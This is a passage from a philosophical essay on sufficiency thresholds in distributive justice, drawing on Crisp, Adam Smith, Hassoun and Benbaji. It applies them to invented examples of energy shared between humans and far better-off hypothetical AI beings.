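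Crisp could make the wealthy relevant in two ways without giving up his absolute line. First, the wealthy might make the poor worse off, by outbidding them for houses or making them ashamed of their clothes. But that would lower the welfare of the poor directly, and some of that loss would surely count as an unmet nonbasic need, which the example excludes. Second, the wealthy, like Crisp's trillions of better-off beings, might show us that the poor had lacked something all along. This defence is more promising, but it makes the threshold depend on what sort of life is possible, and AI beings might show us lives far better than any the wealthy lead.

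So the argument gives some reason to doubt that compassion ends once people's needs are met. But it is weak evidence for an absolute line above bare comfort, because much of the reaction it relies on may come from the contrast with the wealthy.

### A man with nothing to add

Crisp borrowed his spectator from Smith, who seems to have thought that people need very little to be happy. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, quoted in Liberty Fund's *Adam Smith on the Nature of Happiness*, Smith asks what anyone could add to the happiness of a man who has his health, no debts and a clear conscience. He says that further good fortune is superfluous for such a man, who would be frivolous to get very excited about it. He also says that most people are in this condition, despite the misery in the world.

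Smith also thinks this condition is only slightly below the greatest prosperity but very far above the deepest misery. He uses this to explain why spectators find it harder to fully share a person's sorrow than their joy.

Smith's remarks can support an argument for a low threshold, though he wasn't discussing distribution. Compassion, as Crisp understands it, responds to a lack. A healthy man with no debts and a clear conscience lacks almost nothing, so there is nothing for compassion to respond to. A spectator who agreed would feel compassion only for people below this ordinary condition.

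However, the argument depends on there being little to gain above that condition. If the greatest prosperity is 100 on a scale of welfare and the distance to it is a trifle, Smith's man must be at about 95. The line is then low in possessions but very high in welfare. If humans in bare comfort are at 30 and could be at 100, a great deal can be added to their happiness, so a distributor could not cite Smith's reason for stopping to justify leaving them there.

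Adam Smith's man, who is healthy, out of debt and has a clear conscience, also has more than bare comfort. Nobody can give him a clear conscience the way they can give him food and medicine. And a human who lived entirely on what AI beings chose to give him might not feel out of debt.

In some ways, Freiman defends a modern version of this idea, setting the sufficiency threshold at the point where extra income brings diminishing returns. One explanation he mentions is that income below this point lets people meet needs they couldn't meet before, while income above it does less for them. This approach has an advantage over consulting a spectator because researchers can study how income affects well-being, though Freiman notes that their estimates of the point vary. If the returns shrink smoothly from the first dollar, there may be no single point to find, and Arneson's complaint about smooth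 scales applies again.

A threshold of this kind also rises when there are better things to buy. Suppose most people now gain little from income above a certain level. If AI beings then invented a treatment that gave people another forty healthy years, money to pay for it would be worth a great deal to them. The threshold would then be higher, even though the old level of income would still keep them fed, safe and free of pain.

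### Linen shirts and leather shoes

Smith's later work, *The Wealth of Nations*, suggests a more generous standard. In Book V, he counts as necessaries what people need to stay alive and whatever custom makes it indecent for respectable people of the lowest rank to go without. He supposes the Greeks and Romans lived very comfortably without linen. But in most of Europe in his day, a labourer would have been ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, because people would have taken the lack of one as a sign of extreme misconduct. Once people need linen, they need soap too. Smith calls everything else a luxury, including beer in Britain and even wine in the countries that make it.

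Smith drew this distinction for an argument about tax. He thought that taxing necessaries raised wages, because labourers still had to be able to buy them, and that taxing luxuries didn't. He wasn't trying to say how much is enough, but people have since used the passage that way. Pollock (2011), in *Adam Smith's Linen Shirt*, quotes Martin Ravallion's observation that it has often been used to justify the view that poverty is relative.

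The passage is compatible with an absolute threshold of welfare, which can allow for custom as long as it measures how well people's lives go and not what they own. A labourer without a shirt is worse off because he is ashamed and people think badly of him, whereas a Roman without one suffered neither harm. The labourer therefore needs more possessions to reach the same threshold.

This would matter to humans living beside AI beings. If employers, banks and courts dealt only with people who had an AI assistant, a human without one would be in the labourer's position. Bringing humans up to the same level of welfare could then take far more resources than it does now. The food, housing and medicine that made up bare comfort in 2026 might no longer be enough to make a human comfortable.

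Custom can also set the standard too low. Smith reports that in England the poorest respectable man or woman would have been ashamed to go out without leather shoes. In Scotland this was true of men, but women of the same rank could walk about barefoot without discredit, and in France both men and women could. A spectator who simply followed custom would think a barefoot Scottish man lacked something and a barefoot Scottish woman didn't, though her feet were presumably as cold as his.

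Something similar could happen to humans. After a few generations under AI beings, nobody might expect a human to understand how the world worked or to have any say in running it, and humans might feel no shame about this. Their lack of shame wouldn't prove that they had enough. So custom can help us work out what resources people need to reach a given level of welfare, but it is a poor guide to what that level should be.

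### Hassoun's caring person and Benbaji's two lines

Nicole Hassoun, a philosopher at Binghamton University, replaces custom with the judgement of a caring person. In *Sufficiency and the Minimally Good Life*, Hassoun (2021) complains that few defenders of sufficiency have worked out where their threshold lies, and proposes to find it by asking what makes a life minimally good. Her project page at Happiness and Well-Being lists relationships, pleasures, knowledge and worthwhile activities, to the extent that a reasonable and caring person would set them as "a minimal standard of justifiable aspiration". In an essay listed on Psyche's *Nicole Hassoun* page, she asks readers whether they would swap lives with the least fortunate person in their society. Bare comfort would probably fail this test, since few people would exchange their friends and projects for a warm room and regular meals. In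 another article, Hassoun (2021) argues that we can't find the minimum from a first-person or third-person perspective, and need the second-person perspective of someone who is free, reasonable and caring. Crisp's spectator is a third person, so Hassoun would presumably look elsewhere for the threshold. But her method has a difficulty much like his, because people who disagree about where compassion ends may also disagree about what a caring person would accept, and adding that the person is reasonable doesn't settle the disagreement.

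Benbaji draws one line below bare comfort and another above it. The lower one, his pain threshold, applies to moments of a life. A moment falls below it if it has negative value for the person living through it, as when she is in pain. He suggests that Einstein's frustrating search for a unified field theory in his last twenty years might have included many such moments, though his life was still worth living. A person is below the related poverty line if we can predict that a lack of resources will fill her life with pain and frustration. Humans in bare comfort are above both the pain threshold and the poverty line. But they are below the luxury threshold, since even a small benefit could mean more to them than another holiday or a place on a list of the richest people. On Benbaji's view, they still have some priority over AI beings above that threshold, though a large enough benefit to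 an AI being can outweigh it. This account seems more natural than either extreme, since humans in bare comfort are not desperate but could do with a good deal more.

Both accounts need some adjustment before we can use them to work out what AI beings owe to humans. PhilEvents' *Author Meets Critics* describes Hassoun's book *A Minimally Good Life* as arguing from concern for our common humanity, which AI beings don't share. The swap test is also hard to apply. An AI being at 10,000 would probably refuse to swap with any human, just as most humans would refuse to swap with a contented dog. If its refusal counts, no human life is minimally good. But if it has to imagine having human capacities and tastes, it might accept a very modest life, because it would no longer know what it was missing.

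Her argument also requires people to help others only when they can do so without giving up their own ability to live well enough. If an AI being needed to be at 9,500 to live well enough by its own standards, one at 10,000 would not have to give up much. Benbaji's luxury threshold raises a similar problem. An extra fifty units might be a luxury for a being at 10,000, but might hardly be one if its life could go much better.

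### Lines at 30 and 80

The following example is invented, to show how much depends on where the line goes. Equal numbers of humans and AI beings share a fixed supply of energy. Each human gets 60 units of it and has a welfare level of 60. Each AI being gets 200 units and has a welfare level of 10,000, because it gains fifty times as much from each unit as a human does. A human can reach at most 100. (Nobody's welfare would really rise and fall in step with energy like this, but it keeps the sums simple.)

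Suppose the compassion threshold is 30, which is also the level of bare comfort, and only total welfare matters above it. Moving one unit of energy from a human to an AI being lowers the human's welfare by 1 and raises the AI being's by 50. The total rises by 49, so the transfer should go ahead. The same reasoning supports further transfers until each human has lost half their welfare and is at 30, while each AI being is at 11,500. The transfers stop only because another would put the humans below the threshold, where their claims become absolute.

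Crisp's exception for trivial benefits makes even this floor less secure. Suppose that one unit of welfare is trivial for a human and two units are not. Taking humans from 30 to 29 deprives them of something trivial, so they have no priority, and the energy goes to the AI beings. The same is true of taking them from 29 to 28. But the difference between 30 and 28 is nontrivial, so humans have absolute priority when those two levels are compared directly. The rule ranks 29 above 30, 28 above 29, and 30 above 28. A distributor who looked at each cut separately could reduce humans to destitution one unit at a time. To prevent this, someone would have to judge the cuts together, which the compassion principle doesn't require.

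Now suppose the threshold is 80. Humans at 60 are below it, so every nontrivial benefit to them comes first. Raising each human to 80 takes 20 units of energy and lowers each AI being's welfare by 1,000 units, to 9,000. Total welfare falls by 980 for each human helped. Many people would accept this, since the AI beings still have superb lives.

The AI beings could lose much more if some humans were hard to help. Suppose there are 1,000 AI beings with a welfare of 10,000 each, and every human is at 80 except for one, who is at 78. She has a rare illness, and curing it would raise her to 80 but use 198,000 units of energy. Each AI being would have to give up 198 units, which would lower its welfare from 10,000 to 100. Together they would lose 9.9 million units of welfare so that she could gain two. This is the earlier dilemma about how high to set the line, with much larger numbers.

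Freiman says that perhaps the most common objection to sufficiency views is that a society would spend all its resources on raising people to the threshold, whatever everybody else had to give up. One version he cites is Karl Widerquist's article *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*. The minimum comes close to being a maximum here, since AI beings who began at 10,000 end up only twenty units above it.

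Using both lines at once, as Timmer suggests, would avoid the worst of this. Humans at 60 would fall between the two lines, so their interests would get extra weight against those of AI beings but not absolute priority. The woman at 78 would have to do without her cure. But the extra weight would have to be at least fiftyfold to prevent energy from being moved from humans to AI beings, and it isn't obvious why anybody who rejects absolute priority would choose a weight that high.

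### Who decides above the line

Humans fall to 30 in the example because the rule above the threshold is to maximize total welfare. Crisp leaves open which rule applies there, and other rules lead to very different results with the same energy and the same beings.

| Threshold | Rule above it | Each human | Each AI being |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | As much total welfare as possible | 30 | 11,500 |
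| 30 | Extra weight for the worse off | 52 | 10,400 |
| 30 | Everybody keeps what they have | 60 | 10,000 |
| 30 | Equal shares of energy | 100 | 8,000 |
| 80 | As much total welfare as possible | 80 | 9,000 |

The second row uses Crisp's schedule of weights for the priority view and gives every unit of an AI being's welfare the schedule's lowest weight, 1. The first unit of welfare taken from a human at 60 then has a value of 42, while the AI being's gain has a value of 50, so the energy goes to the AI being. Once humans are down to 52, the next unit would have a value of 50 for both the human and the AI being, so there is no reason to take more. Crisp can't adopt this rule, because the compassion principle denies any priority above the line. The rule does far more for humans than maximizing total welfare would, but they still lose eight units each.

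Equal shares would come to 130 units of energy each. Humans can use only 100, and the table is based on the assumption that they return the rest. The compassion principle doesn't rule out equal shares, but Crisp rejects the value of equality, so he would need another reason for them. Somebody might argue that nobody made the sunlight the energy comes from, so nobody has a better claim to it than anybody else.

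A rule that allowed only voluntary exchanges would also protect humans. Benbaji considers a case in which one person would gladly pay another to put up with a pain, and both would be better off. Here, AI beings would have to offer humans something worth more to them than the energy, such as medical treatment that used very little energy. Humans might then end up above 60 while the AI beings gained too. If AI beings had nothing like that to offer, humans would keep their energy.

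The simplest way to hold humans at 60 is to let everybody keep what they have, but this works only if the humans own the energy. If AI beings built the power stations and had been supplying humans as a favour, a rule that protected property would let them cut the supply until humans were at 30, when compassion would require them to stop cutting. Humans who owned the power stations would be safe under this rule, even with the threshold at 30.
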